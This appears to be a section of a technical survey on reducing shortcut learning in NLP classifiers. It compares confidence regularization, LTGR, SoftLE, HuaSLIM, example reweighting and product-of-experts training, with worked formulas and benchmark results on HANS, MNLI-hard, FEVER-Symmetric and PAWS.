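In natural data, nobody knows the true shortcut degree of an example. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut and checking whether the score finds it. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, did this for a score based on gradients, here meaning the direction in which training on an example would move the model's parameters. The score combines two quantities. The first, $A(s)$, is the cosine between the gradient of example $s$ and the average gradient on a validation set that rewards real reasoning. The second, $R(s)$, is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning steps before it. The score is high when the first is low and the second is high:

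$$S(s) = \alpha\max(0,\,\tau_A - A(s)) + \beta\max(0,\,R(s) - \tau_R)$$

Cao and colleagues set $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $\tau_A = 0.3$ and $\tau_R = 0.5$. An example with $A = -0.1$ and $R = 0.7$ then scores $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. A classifier that outputs only a label has no reasoning steps, so $R$ is 1 for every example and scores differ only through $A$. Computing the score also requires validation data in which the shortcut fails, and collecting such data usually requires already knowing the shortcut.

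The test used a very small model and three artificial tasks with 2,000 training examples each. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. In each task, 70% of the training examples followed the shortcut rule and the rest followed the true one. The score had a correlation of 0.67 with the true shortcut rate. When used to detect shortcut examples, it reached an F1 of 0.64, where F1 combines the share of flagged examples that were correctly flagged with the share of shortcut examples found. Flagging every example with a confidence above 0.9 did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.69.

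Neither result is impressive. If the 70% are the examples the method should find, flagging the entire training set would give an F1 of about 0.82. A version of the method that only reweights examples reached only slightly more, 0.85. The planted shortcut is also unlike most natural ones. For example, 6 + 1 is labelled "at least 10" because the first number is above 5. That label is wrong, so the score may partly be detecting label errors.

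A more informative design varies how common the planted cue is. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports such a test on small photographs, in which some of the training images of dogs had a coloured patch in the corner. As the share of patched dogs grew, accuracy fell on dogs without the patch and on ships with it, so the model was relying more on the patch. The paper's method then traced errors on patched ships back to the most harmful training images and to the regions within them responsible for the error. The share of attribution that fell on the patch rose with the model's reliance on it. The experiments described here did not test LTGR or SoftLE in this way. The tracing method, however, starts from test images that the model gets wrong because of the shortcut, and someone has to find those first.

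## Turning the score into training targets

Once every training example has a shortcut degree, what remains is mostly ordinary distillation. Confidence regularization and LTGR follow the same steps:

1. Train a teacher on the ordinary labels, then freeze its parameters.
2. Run the teacher on every training example and record its probability for each label.
3. Soften these probabilities according to the example's shortcut degree.
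4. Train a new model of the same architecture and size on the softened probabilities.
5. Discard the teacher and use only the student.

The teacher needs no protection against shortcuts, because step 3 adjusts its predictions. Utama and colleagues use BERT-base for both models and compute the targets once, before the student's training starts, so training the student takes about as much compute as training an ordinary classifier, and the extra compute goes to the teacher. He, Deng and colleagues report that SoftLE, which also trains two models, takes about seven hours for MNLI on an A100 graphics processor, or roughly half that if a suitable teacher already exists. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, note that confidence regularization is also hard to train end to end, because the student cannot start until the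 teacher is finished.

### A separate temperature for each example

Let $\hat p_k$ be the teacher's probability for label $k$, and $b$ the example's shortcut degree. Both methods raise each probability to the power $1-b$ and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_k = \frac{\hat p_k^{\,1-b}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \hat p_j^{\,1-b}}$$

A power of $1-b$ has the same effect as a temperature of $1/(1-b)$, so every example gets its own temperature.

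Suppose the teacher gives the bamboo-sticks pair probabilities of 0.90 for contradiction, 0.08 for neutral and 0.02 for entailment. With $b = 0.5$, the formula takes the square root of each probability, which gives 0.949, 0.283 and 0.141. Dividing these by their sum, 1.373, gives 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10.

| Shortcut degree | Temperature | Softened target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69, 0.21, 0.10 |
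| 0.9 | 10 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.28 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

As with any temperature, the order of the labels does not change as long as $b$ is below 1. Du and colleagues give this as one reason LTGR does not lose accuracy on familiar data.

Softening could weaken a shortcut by reducing the odds between labels. The teacher's odds of contradiction over neutral are 11.25 to 1, while the target's are only 1.27 to 1 at $b = 0.9$. If "not" caused the teacher's high odds, a student that matches the target learns to treat "not" as weak evidence, which a modest amount of evidence from the premise can outweigh.

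The formula softens the whole prediction, including any part that came from a proper comparison of the two sentences. Softening therefore works only if the student can learn to rely on that comparison from other examples, which have low scores and sharp targets. Because the order of the labels survives, a student can also keep using the cue with less confidence, and it will give the same answer as before when nothing else in the input favors a different label. Du and colleagues find that LTGR's student still concentrates on shortcut words in some examples.

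The effect of a score also depends on how confident the teacher is. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the target for the first label is still 0.94 at $b = 0.5$, and falls to 0.50 at $b = 0.9$. Teachers are often this confident on their training data, so moderate scores may barely change the targets.

Confidence regularization has the opposite problem at the low end of the scale, because it softens the teacher's prediction even for an example without a cue. Such an example still scores about one third, so its temperature is 1.5 and the teacher's probability of 0.90 falls to 0.78.

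### Mixing in the true label

Confidence regularization trains the student on the softened targets alone. LTGR adds the ordinary label $y$, with a weight $\alpha$ that sets the balance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,p) + \alpha\,H(q,p)$$

Here $p$ is the student's prediction and $H$ is the cross-entropy. Du and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.8$ for all models. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms together equal a single cross-entropy with the combined target $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha q$. In the worked example, the combined target for contradiction is 0.92 at $b = 0$, 0.75 at $b = 0.5$ and 0.52 at $b = 0.9$. At $b = 1$ it is

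$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.47$$

and the other two labels get 0.27 each. Even for the strongest shortcut example, the best possible prediction therefore still favours the true label, but with a confidence of only 0.47. This extreme case is identical to label smoothing, an older technique that takes a fixed share of probability from the true label and spreads it evenly over all labels.

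(Anyone reimplementing the loss should apply the softmax to the student's logits. Du and colleagues describe the quantity inside it as the student's softmax probability. Taken literally, this would apply the softmax twice, and the student's confidence could never exceed 0.58.)

Accuracy on MNLI-hard rises with $\alpha$, but $\alpha = 0.9$ is too high. Du and colleagues explain that the student then relies mainly on the softened targets, which are close to one third each for examples with a shortcut degree near 1. This seems to conflict with confidence regularization, which amounts to $\alpha = 1$ and still works on MNLI. The results probably differ because the two methods give high scores to different numbers of examples. According to Utama and colleagues, the bias-only model for word overlap gives the true label a probability above 0.8 in only 12% of MNLI examples. In LTGR, just over half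 of the examples have a suspicious word among their two most important ones, which puts their score at 0.5 or more if the scaling halves the sum. The more examples a method softens heavily, the more it needs the true labels. On QQP, where Utama and colleagues' targets are mostly close to uniform, their method has the same problem.

Utama and colleagues consider it an advantage that confidence regularization has no mixing weight, because most out-of-distribution test sets come without separate data for tuning one. This is a fair criticism of LTGR, whose published analysis of $\alpha$ uses MNLI-hard, one of the sets also used to evaluate it. But the size and training time of the bias-only model act as a hidden setting in confidence regularization. A larger or longer-trained bias-only model is usually more confident on the training data, which makes the targets softer.

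The true label also matters when the teacher is wrong. Suppose the loading-dock pair is in the training set and "not" misleads the teacher, which gives contradiction 0.90 and the correct answer, entailment, 0.02. The bias-only model makes the same mistake, so the shortcut degree is low, about 0.04. Confidence regularization then trains the student towards contradiction with a probability of 0.89. LTGR's loss would reduce this to 0.71 at the same score and raise entailment to 0.22, which is better but still favours the wrong answer. A teacher that has trained for several epochs probably gets few training examples wrong, but those few are likely to include the counterexamples that a student most needs. (When an attacker has flipped labels, the true-label term does harm instead, since it trains the student on the false label.)

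### SoftLE's dummy class

SoftLE avoids the teacher's mistakes by using the teacher only for the score. It starts from the given label and moves a share $s$ of its probability, the shortcut degree, to an extra class that means nothing. For three labels of which the second is correct, the target changes from $[0, 1, 0]$ to

$$[0,\ 1-s,\ 0,\ s]$$

At a teacher confidence of 0.99, the training target is 0.556 for the correct label and 0.444 for the dummy class. At test time, SoftLE ignores the dummy class and predicts the most probable real label.

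This looks like softening but has a different effect. Let $r$ be the student's probability for the dummy class, and let $\tilde p_c$ be its probability for the correct label after removing the dummy class and rescaling the rest. Then $p_c = (1-r)\,\tilde p_c$, and the loss splits into two parts:

$$-(1-s)\ln p_c - s\ln r \;=\; -(1-s)\ln \tilde p_c \;-\; \big[(1-s)\ln(1-r) + s\ln r\big]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the real labels, multiplied by $1-s$. It is lowest when $\tilde p_c = 1$, so the student still learns to be completely certain about which real label is correct. The second part trains the student to predict the shortcut degree. SoftLE therefore combines example reweighting with an extra prediction task.

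The reweighting is mild. Examples above the confidence threshold get weights between about 0.53 and 0.76, and the rest get 1. Almost every example probably exceeds the threshold, so most weights are in that narrow range. If SoftLE helps, some of the benefit may come from the extra task or the training schedule rather than the reweighting.

He, Deng and colleagues explain the method differently, arguing that the altered label is less predictable from the biased features, so the student has to use the remaining features to reach a high probability. But the target for the correct label is also lower, at 0.556 instead of 1, so the student does not need the remaining features to reach it.

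The schedule matters, at least on FEVER. The student trains on hard labels for the first two epochs and on the altered labels after that. He, Deng and colleagues compared this with other schedules (accuracy in per cent):

| Training | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric v1 | FEVER-Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 85.6 | 55.1 | 62.2 |
| SoftLE labels throughout | 86.6 | 57.7 | 63.9 |
| Hard labels in the first two epochs | 87.5 | 60.3 | 66.9 |
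| Hard labels in the last two epochs | 87.1 | 57.8 | 64.4 |

On both symmetric sets, the warm-up increases the gain over the ordinary model by a factor of roughly two or more. This is odd if models learn shortcuts first, because the warm-up leaves the student unprotected in the early epochs. He, Deng and colleagues nevertheless see the result as support for early shortcut learning. In their account, the student first uses superficial features to learn quickly, and the altered labels then stop it from relying on them alone. That is possible, but the experiment does not test it. The warm-up's advantage on version 1 is also only about 19 of roughly 700 examples, and the comparison includes no measure of variation between training runs.

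### HuaSLIM's temperature and attention objective

Ren and Xiong adjust the temperature directly. They add the shortcut degree $b$ to a constant $T$ and divide the teacher's logits by the sum:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/(T+b)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/(T+b)}}$$

Adding the score to a constant softens the target much less than using a temperature of $1/(1-b)$. If the constant is 1, a shortcut degree of 0.9 gives a temperature of 1.9 instead of 10, and the target in the worked example becomes 0.71, 0.20 and 0.10. No finite score makes the target uniform. Addition also works with HuaSLIM's scores above 1, which would make the exponent in the power formula negative and reverse the order of the labels.

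Like LTGR, HuaSLIM mixes the softened target with the true label. It also trains the student to distribute its attention like a simulated human reader. Ren and Xiong put an extra attention layer on top of BERT, which gives each word a weight and averages the word representations accordingly. A second loss measures the squared difference between these weights and the simulated human ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{w=1}^{N}\left(a^{\text{model}}_{i,w} - a^{\text{human}}_{i,w}\right)^2$$

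where $M$ is the number of examples and $N$ the number of words in each. The total loss is the sum of the distillation loss and this one.

Of the two additions, the varying temperature contributes much more than the attention loss. The full method scores 70.1% on HANS, against 61.5% for ordinary BERT. It scores 68.9% without the attention loss and 64.2% with a constant temperature. The pattern is similar on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, with 61.7% for the full method, 61.2% without the attention loss and 56.8% with a constant temperature. The attention loss matters a good deal only on the non-paraphrases in PAWS, where accuracy falls from 52.7% to 46.4% without it and to 35.0% with a constant temperature.

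### Example reweighting

The two main alternatives to softening keep the ordinary labels and change how strongly each example affects training. Both usually start from the same bias-only model as confidence regularization. Below, $b_k$ is the bias-only model's probability for label $k$, and $c$ is the true label.

Example reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is small for biased examples. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses the simplest choice, $1 - b_c$, as a baseline. With the bias-only probabilities from the earlier example, the bamboo pair (0.90) gets a weight of 0.10 and the loading-dock pair (0.04) gets a weight of 0.96.

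Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, call their version debiased focal loss. It raises the weight to a power $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-b_c)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_c$$

With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 2$, the bamboo pair's weight is only 0.01, so the example has almost no influence. The bias-only model and the main model train at the same time, but the bias-only loss doesn't update any parameters they share. Otherwise the main model would learn the shortcut through those parameters.

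Reweighting cannot work when every example looks equally biased. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial cue to MNLI, a token at the start of the hypothesis that matched the correct label only 3% of the time. The token lets a model rule out one of the three labels. The bias-only model then gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 in almost every example, so the weights are nearly equal and training hardly changes. Confidence regularization would also fail here, because a shortcut degree of 0.5 everywhere means a temperature of 2 everywhere, which is ordinary distillation.

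### Product of experts

In a product of experts, the student trains as half of a team. Its prediction is multiplied, label by label, by that of the bias-only model, and the loss applies to the rescaled product:

$$p' = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_{j} p_j\,b_j}$$

In this formula $b$ stands for the bias-only model's whole list of probabilities. Only the student is kept for testing.

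If the bias-only model already gives the right answer, the product is right whatever the student predicts, within reason, and the student has little to learn. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, work out the two limiting cases. When the bias-only model is certain and correct, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the example. When it gives every label the same probability, the product equals the student's own prediction and training is ordinary. They also rewrite the loss as the usual one plus a penalty:

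$$-\ln p'_c = -\ln p_c + \ln\sum_{k} p_k\,b_k - \ln b_c$$

The last term does not depend on the student. The middle term grows when the student puts its probability on the same labels as the bias-only model, so it penalizes the student for agreeing with that model.

Clark and colleagues give a probabilistic justification for the method. Multiplying the two predictions is correct if the biased features and the rest of the input are independent given the label, and if all labels are equally common. The student should then learn to predict the label from the rest of the input.

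Clark and colleagues built a case in which the independence assumption fails. They again put a token at the start of the hypothesis, and added a second token at the end that showed whether the first was informative or random. The bias-only model saw only the first token. The student learned from the second token when the bias-only model was unreliable, and subtracted that model's expected answer from its own. This biased the student against the label suggested by the first token. When that token was random, the student gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give 33%.

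Their remedy, learned-mixin, lets the model decide for each input $x$ how much to trust the bias-only prediction:

$$p' = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is a learned number that cannot be negative. In the artificial case it was practically zero when the first token was random and about 1.9 otherwise, and the average probability was 34.5%. Another risk is that the model can set $g(x)$ to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut as part of its own prediction. Clark and colleagues add a penalty to counter this, but they had to tune its strength on the test sets.

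A product can easily handle several known shortcuts by including one bias-only model for each. Mahabadi and colleagues do this, but for debiased focal loss they average the bias-only models' outputs instead. Utama and colleagues leave combining several biases to future work.

A method's name does not always describe it accurately. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* actually uses reweighting, since its formula weights examples and never multiplies two predictions. It quotes weights of about 0.3 and 2.8, which differ by a factor of nine, but its formula allows a factor of at most 5.2 with three labels. Its comparison of different strengths is a simulation, so it is weak evidence about either product of experts or reweighting.

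### Comparing the gradients

For any target $q$ whose entries add up to one, gradient descent on the cross-entropy changes the logit of label $k$ in proportion to $q_k - p_k$. Reweighting multiplies this difference by the example's weight. A product of experts replaces the student's prediction $p_k$ in the difference with the joint prediction $p'_k$.

The table shows the resulting push on the correct label's logit. A positive number makes the student more confident in the correct label, and a negative number less confident. The untrained student gives each label a probability of one third. The confident student gives the correct label 0.94, neutral 0.05 and entailment 0.02. The shortcut degree is 0.90 for the bamboo pair and 0.04 for the loading-dock pair. The teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 in both pairs.

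| Objective | Bamboo pair, untrained student | Bamboo pair, confident student | Loading-dock pair, untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | +0.67 | +0.06 | +0.67 |
| Reweighting by $1-b_c$ | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.64 |
| Product of experts | +0.10 | +0.00 | +0.96 |
| Confidence regularization | +0.07 | −0.53 | +0.56 |
| LTGR's loss | +0.19 | −0.41 | +0.58 |

Utama and colleagues argue that reweighting and products of experts waste data, while softening lets the student learn from every example. The first column only partly supports this, because at the start of training confidence regularization pushes the student towards the correct answer no harder than reweighting does. LTGR does better because its loss includes the true label.

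In the second column, where the student is already confident, the bamboo pair has almost no influence on training under reweighting or a product of experts. Under softening, it strongly pushes the student's confidence back down, because the student is now more certain than the target. Reweighting never reverses the direction of the push, so a model large enough to fit every example can still become certain about the biased ones, only more slowly.

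In the third column, the product of experts is the only objective that gives a counterexample more weight than ordinary training does. This helps if the bias-only model has identified a real shortcut, but it also gives more weight to any mislabelled example that the bias-only model appears to get wrong.

He, Zha and Wang's training schedule gives an idea of how much signal a product of experts removes. Because their models converged slowly, they trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four, and two older architectures for 80 instead of 30. They also note that the method effectively shrinks the training set.

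### How much of the gain comes from softening by score

Distillation may help even without a shortcut score, so Utama and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately. On HANS, ordinary BERT scored 61.1%, self-distillation without extra softening 64.4%, and the full method 69.1%. HuaSLIM with a constant temperature scored almost the same as self-distillation, 64.2%, although that model also had the attention loss. Retraining on a teacher's predictions therefore seems to add about three points, and varying the softness with the score roughly another five.

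In a third version, Utama and colleagues trained on ordinary labels and weighted each example by the softened probability of its correct label. This scored 65.3%, so neither part alone explains the result. However, this reweighting is weak. In the worked example, the bamboo pair would get a weight of 0.41 and an unbiased pair 0.90, a factor of about two, while weights of $1-b_c$ would differ by a factor of nearly ten. The experiment therefore does not show that softening beats full-strength reweighting.

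## What happens to accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

In published tests, softened targets raise accuracy on data where the shortcut fails, and usually reduce it little or not at all on familiar data. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the softened student, an ordinary model and a product of experts, all based on BERT-base.

| Method | Runs | Test data | Ordinary model | Softened targets | Product of experts |
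|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence regularization, word overlap | 5 | MNLI (test set) | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| | 5 | HANS | 61.1 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| Confidence regularization, hypothesis wording | 5 | MNLI | 84.3 | 84.6 | 83.5 |
| | 5 | MNLI-hard | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| Confidence regularization, claim wording | 5 | FEVER | 85.8 | 86.4 | 83.3 |
| | 5 | FEVER-Symmetric v1 | 57.9 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
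| | 5 | FEVER-Symmetric v2 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| LTGR | 3 | MNLI | 84.20 | 84.39 | 82.19 |
| | 3 | MNLI-hard | 75.38 | 77.12 | 77.08 |
| | 3 | HANS | 52.17 | 58.03 | 58.57 |
| | 3 | FEVER | 85.10 | 85.46 | 82.35 |
| | 3 | FEVER-Symmetric v1 | 54.01 | 57.88 | 58.09 |
| | 3 | FEVER-Symmetric v2 | 62.40 | 65.03 | 64.27 |
| SoftLE | not given | MNLI | 84.5 | 81.2 | – |
| | not given | HANS | 62.4 | 68.1 | – |

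Utama and colleagues train a separate student for each cue and test it only on the matching test set, while a single LTGR student is tested on both MNLI-hard and HANS. Utama and colleagues' MNLI test-set figures come from one model per method because the test server limits submissions. On the development data, the student trained against word overlap averages 84.3% over five runs, the same as ordinary BERT.

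Almost all of the 8-point gain on HANS (7 in the paper's abstract) comes from two of the three kinds of item. Accuracy rises from 52.7% to 66.5% when the hypothesis repeats consecutive words of the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% when it is a complete clause of the premise. When the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in a different order, accuracy rises only from 72.4% to 73.3%.

Confidence regularization and LTGR improve accuracy on MNLI-hard and FEVER-Symmetric by 1.5 to 3.9 points. Both methods still score about 60% or less on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, where a model that uses only the claim would score 50%. Du and colleagues report smaller gains from LTGR with DistilBERT, a smaller model (2.1 points on HANS and 0.7 on MNLI-hard), than with BERT (5.9 and 1.7).

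Product of experts does slightly better than softened targets on HANS and the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, and clearly better on MNLI-hard in the 2020 study, but its in-distribution accuracy is 1.1 to 3.1 points lower. Utama and colleagues traced most of this loss on MNLI to the examples that the bias-only model can solve. When they put the bias-only model back into the product at test time, accuracy rose to the level of ordinary BERT on MNLI and fell to that level on HANS. During training, the student had evidently relied on the bias-only model for the examples that model can solve.

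It is less obvious why softened targets cost nothing. The shortcut predicts the label in the familiar test data, so a student that stops using it should lose some accuracy there. One likely explanation is that the student still follows the cue when nothing contradicts it. Another is that self-distillation compensates for the loss. Without any extra softening, it raised MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 84.6%, so the full method, at 84.3%, may have a small cost that the comparison with ordinary BERT hides. (A difference of 0.3 points is also within the usual variation between runs.)

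SoftLE is the exception on MNLI, where its accuracy drops by 3.3 points, or about 320 more errors on a development set of just under 10,000 pairs. He, Deng and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is surprising for a method that only mildly reweights the examples. Part of it may come from the training set-up, since the student's learning rate rose gradually over the first 2,000 steps and the ordinary model's did not. The drop was much smaller with RoBERTa on FEVER, where in-distribution accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric rose from 59.2% to 63.2% and from 64.7% to 67.5%.

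### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

The three ordinary BERT models in the table score between 84% and 85% on MNLI, but 52.17%, 61.1% and 62.4% on HANS. LTGR's debiased student scores 58.03% on HANS, lower than the ordinary models in the other two papers.

Du and colleagues attribute their low baseline to the classifier they placed on top of BERT. It is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the sequence in both directions, followed by pooling and a final layer. They chose it because it made word importance easier to analyze, but they suspect it worsens shortcut learning. They retrained the competing methods with the same classifier, so comparisons within their tables are fair.

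Training time also affects accuracy on unfamiliar data. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) trains BERT on MNLI for the usual three epochs, but reports that training beyond ten epochs significantly improves HANS accuracy in all its settings. A new method trained for longer than its baseline could therefore appear to reduce a shortcut when the improvement came from the extra epochs.

Copying figures from earlier papers hides such differences. Product of experts scores 58.57% on HANS in the LTGR paper, 64.6% in the SoftLE paper, 68.5% in *DBR* and 69.2% in the confidence regularization paper. This range is wider than any method's gain in the table above. The scores vary because the papers use different bias-only models and training set-ups, so product of experts is not a fixed baseline.

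Mendelson and Belinkov avoided the problem by re-implementing several methods in one codebase and training each model five times. They report HANS accuracy on non-entailed pairs only, where the overlap rule is always wrong. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

| Method | HANS, reordered words | HANS, consecutive words | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 6.5 ± 3.0 | 56.0 ± 2.0 |
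| Confidence regularization | 53.2 ± 14.2 | 18.4 ± 5.9 | 56.2 ± 2.0 |
| Product of experts | 65.3 ± 4.8 | 17.4 ± 1.8 | 61.9 ± 1.6 |
| Debiased focal loss | 67.4 ± 9.7 | 28.4 ± 6.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

Confidence regularization does much worse here than in the original paper, with practically no gain on FEVER-Symmetric. The comparison is not quite fair, because its bias-only model was a BERT that had to learn the shortcut from a small subset of the data, while the other two methods in the table used bias-only models built for the known cue. The result still suggests that confidence regularization depends heavily on a good shortcut score. Even the best method in the table gets fewer than a third of the consecutive-word pairs right.

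### Shuffling the shortcut scores

Plain self-distillation accounts for 3.3 of the 8 points that confidence regularization gains on HANS. The full method also softens the targets more overall than self-distillation does, so some or all of the other 4.7 points could come from the amount of softening rather than from using the shortcut score to soften the right examples.

As a better control, Du and colleagues randomly reassigned LTGR's shortcut degrees among the training examples and trained a student on the resulting targets. This kept the same set of shortcut degrees but removed their connection to the examples. They also tested each half of the shortcut degree alone.

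| Shortcut degree used | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| Shuffled scores | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |
| Suspicious words only | 84.28 | 76.56 | 57.12 |
| Early learning only | 84.35 | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| Full LTGR score | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |

On HANS, training with meaningless scores still gains 3.11 points, or 53% of LTGR's 5.86-point gain. This is close to the 3.3 points that self-distillation added in the 2020 study, so most of the 3.11-point gain may come from retraining on a teacher's predictions, regardless of the scores. LTGR's table has no plain self-distillation result that could confirm this.

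Shuffling has the opposite effect on MNLI-hard, where accuracy falls 1.72 points below that of the ordinary model. This is probably because shuffling softens the targets for many examples that have no useful cue, from which the student could learn the real task, while many shortcut examples keep sharp targets. Assigning the scores to the right examples adds 3.46 points on this test set, and LTGR would have no gain without it.

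The score thus contributes all of the gain on MNLI-hard but slightly less than half of the gain on HANS. This makes sense, since LTGR targets suspicious words and HANS tests word overlap. Confidence regularization uses overlap features for HANS, which may be why a larger share of its HANS gain remains after subtracting the gain from self-distillation.

LTGR's results are averages of only three runs. In the 2020 study, HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for both ordinary BERT and confidence regularization. If LTGR's runs vary as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about one point. The 2.75-point gap between shuffled and real scores on HANS is then probably not due to chance. However, the full score's 0.91-point gain over suspicious words alone could easily be due to chance, so the case for including early learning in the score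 is weak.

### Calibration

Utama and colleagues also measured expected calibration error. On matched MNLI data, it fell from 9.0% for ordinary BERT to 5.4% with confidence regularization, compared with 7.7% for product of experts and 9.9% for learned-mixin. On mismatched data, confidence regularization reduced it from 8.5% to 5.6%.

Any method that lowers an overconfident model's confidence should reduce its calibration error. Dividing an ordinary model's logits by a single well-chosen temperature after training could also do this, without changing any prediction or removing any shortcut. The paper gives no calibration error for plain self-distillation, so it is unclear whether softening by shortcut degree reduces the error any further.

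The HANS plots are more relevant. On non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis repeats consecutive words of the premise, the regularized model was less confident than ordinary BERT, and its confident predictions were more often correct. This is useful if a system can pass uncertain cases to a person. But those pairs test the same shortcut that the bias-only model had been given, so the result may not hold for an unknown shortcut.

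### The failure on QQP

Confidence regularization works poorly on QQP, the question-pair dataset. The table gives PAWS accuracy separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases because the overall accuracy doesn't show how the method falls short. The bias-only model uses word overlap, and the figures are averages of five runs.

| Method | QQP, paraphrases | QQP, non-paraphrases | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases |
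|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |

The regularized student still misclassifies about 80% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS as paraphrases. It also loses 3.4 points of accuracy on ordinary QQP paraphrases, so the usual claim that the method preserves in-distribution accuracy does not hold here.

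Utama and colleagues attribute the failure to the large number of biased examples. Almost 80% of the QQP training data can be classified correctly from word overlap alone. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of QQP examples, compared with 12% in MNLI, so more than half of the QQP targets are heavily softened. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, the target is 0.69 at a shortcut degree of 0.8 and 0.60 at 0.9. With only two labels, these targets are not far from the 0.5 of a random guess, and too few examples with sharp targets remain to teach the student the task.

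Product of experts and learned-mixin score much higher on PAWS, partly because they answer "not a paraphrase" more often. Product of experts gains 40.1 points on non-paraphrases and loses 25.9 on paraphrases. With both classes weighted equally, its accuracy rises from 53.4% to 60.5%, while confidence regularization reaches only 55.4% and guessing would give 50%.

Overall accuracy makes the improvement look larger. About 31% of the pairs in this part of PAWS are paraphrases, which puts overall accuracy at roughly 56% for product of experts and 37% for ordinary BERT. A model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score 69%, more than any of these models.

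Every method in the table already trades accuracy on one class for accuracy on the other. This includes the method of Utama and colleagues, which they argue finds a balance point beyond which accuracy on non-paraphrases cannot rise without hurting accuracy on paraphrases. Whether 91.0% and 19.8% is a better result than 71.0% and 49.9% depends on how much each kind of error matters.

The problem is probably a lack of counterexamples, which weighting and softening can't replace. QQP has only about 200 non-paraphrase pairs whose sentences use exactly the same words. To test this, Utama and colleagues added up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data and evaluated the models on 10,000 others. With all 2,500 pairs, ordinary BERT reached 71.63% overall and confidence regularization reached 77.05%. Product of experts reached 93% on non-paraphrases but lost much of its accuracy on paraphrases. A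 small set of real counterexamples helped far more than any of the methods alone, and it also made softening more useful.

### Whether the debiased model still encodes the shortcut

A model whose predictions improve may still contain the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov tested for this with a probe, a simple linear classifier that receives only the model's internal representation of a sentence pair. The probe predicts whether the pair has a certain surface property, such as a hypothesis that contains a negation word or is made entirely of words from the premise. Half of the pairs in the probe's data have the property.

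They measure how easily the probe can extract this information by the number of bits needed to transmit the answers to someone who already has the representations. The fewer bits this takes, the more accessible the information is. The result is a compression ratio:

$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is the number of bits needed to send the answers without the probe's predictions, which is one bit per pair for a yes-or-no property. $L_{\text{online}}$ is the number needed when the probe predicts each new batch of answers after learning from the earlier ones. For the 18,542 training pairs of the MNLI overlap probe, $L_{\text{online}}$ is about 5,800 bits at a ratio of 3.2 and about 4,000 at a ratio of 4.6.

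On average, word overlap was easier to extract from BERT debiased with confidence regularization than from ordinary BERT, although the debiased model did better on HANS. All the other debiasing methods tested on MNLI also made overlap easier to extract. With debiased focal loss, a stronger setting increased this effect.

The pattern is less consistent than the paper's title, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, suggests. On SNLI, confidence regularization lowered the ratio for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 but still improved accuracy on HANS. On FEVER, the ratio for negation words hardly changed (2.97 and 3.03). Across methods, robustness and extractability correlate positively in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is significant at the 5% level.

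It is also unclear whether more accessible information is a bad sign. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that information about negation may help a model generalize. A model may also need to detect high word overlap to treat such pairs with more care. The probe shows that the information is present, but not how the model uses it.

*UNMASK* provides some support for this reply. It uses the shortcuts it discovers to build groups of examples in which a cue occurs equally often with each label, then retrains only the last layer of the classifier on these groups. This improved HANS accuracy by up to 12.58 points. Since the lower layers did not change, the overlap information must have been as accessible as before, and the improvement came from a change in how the last layer uses the representation.

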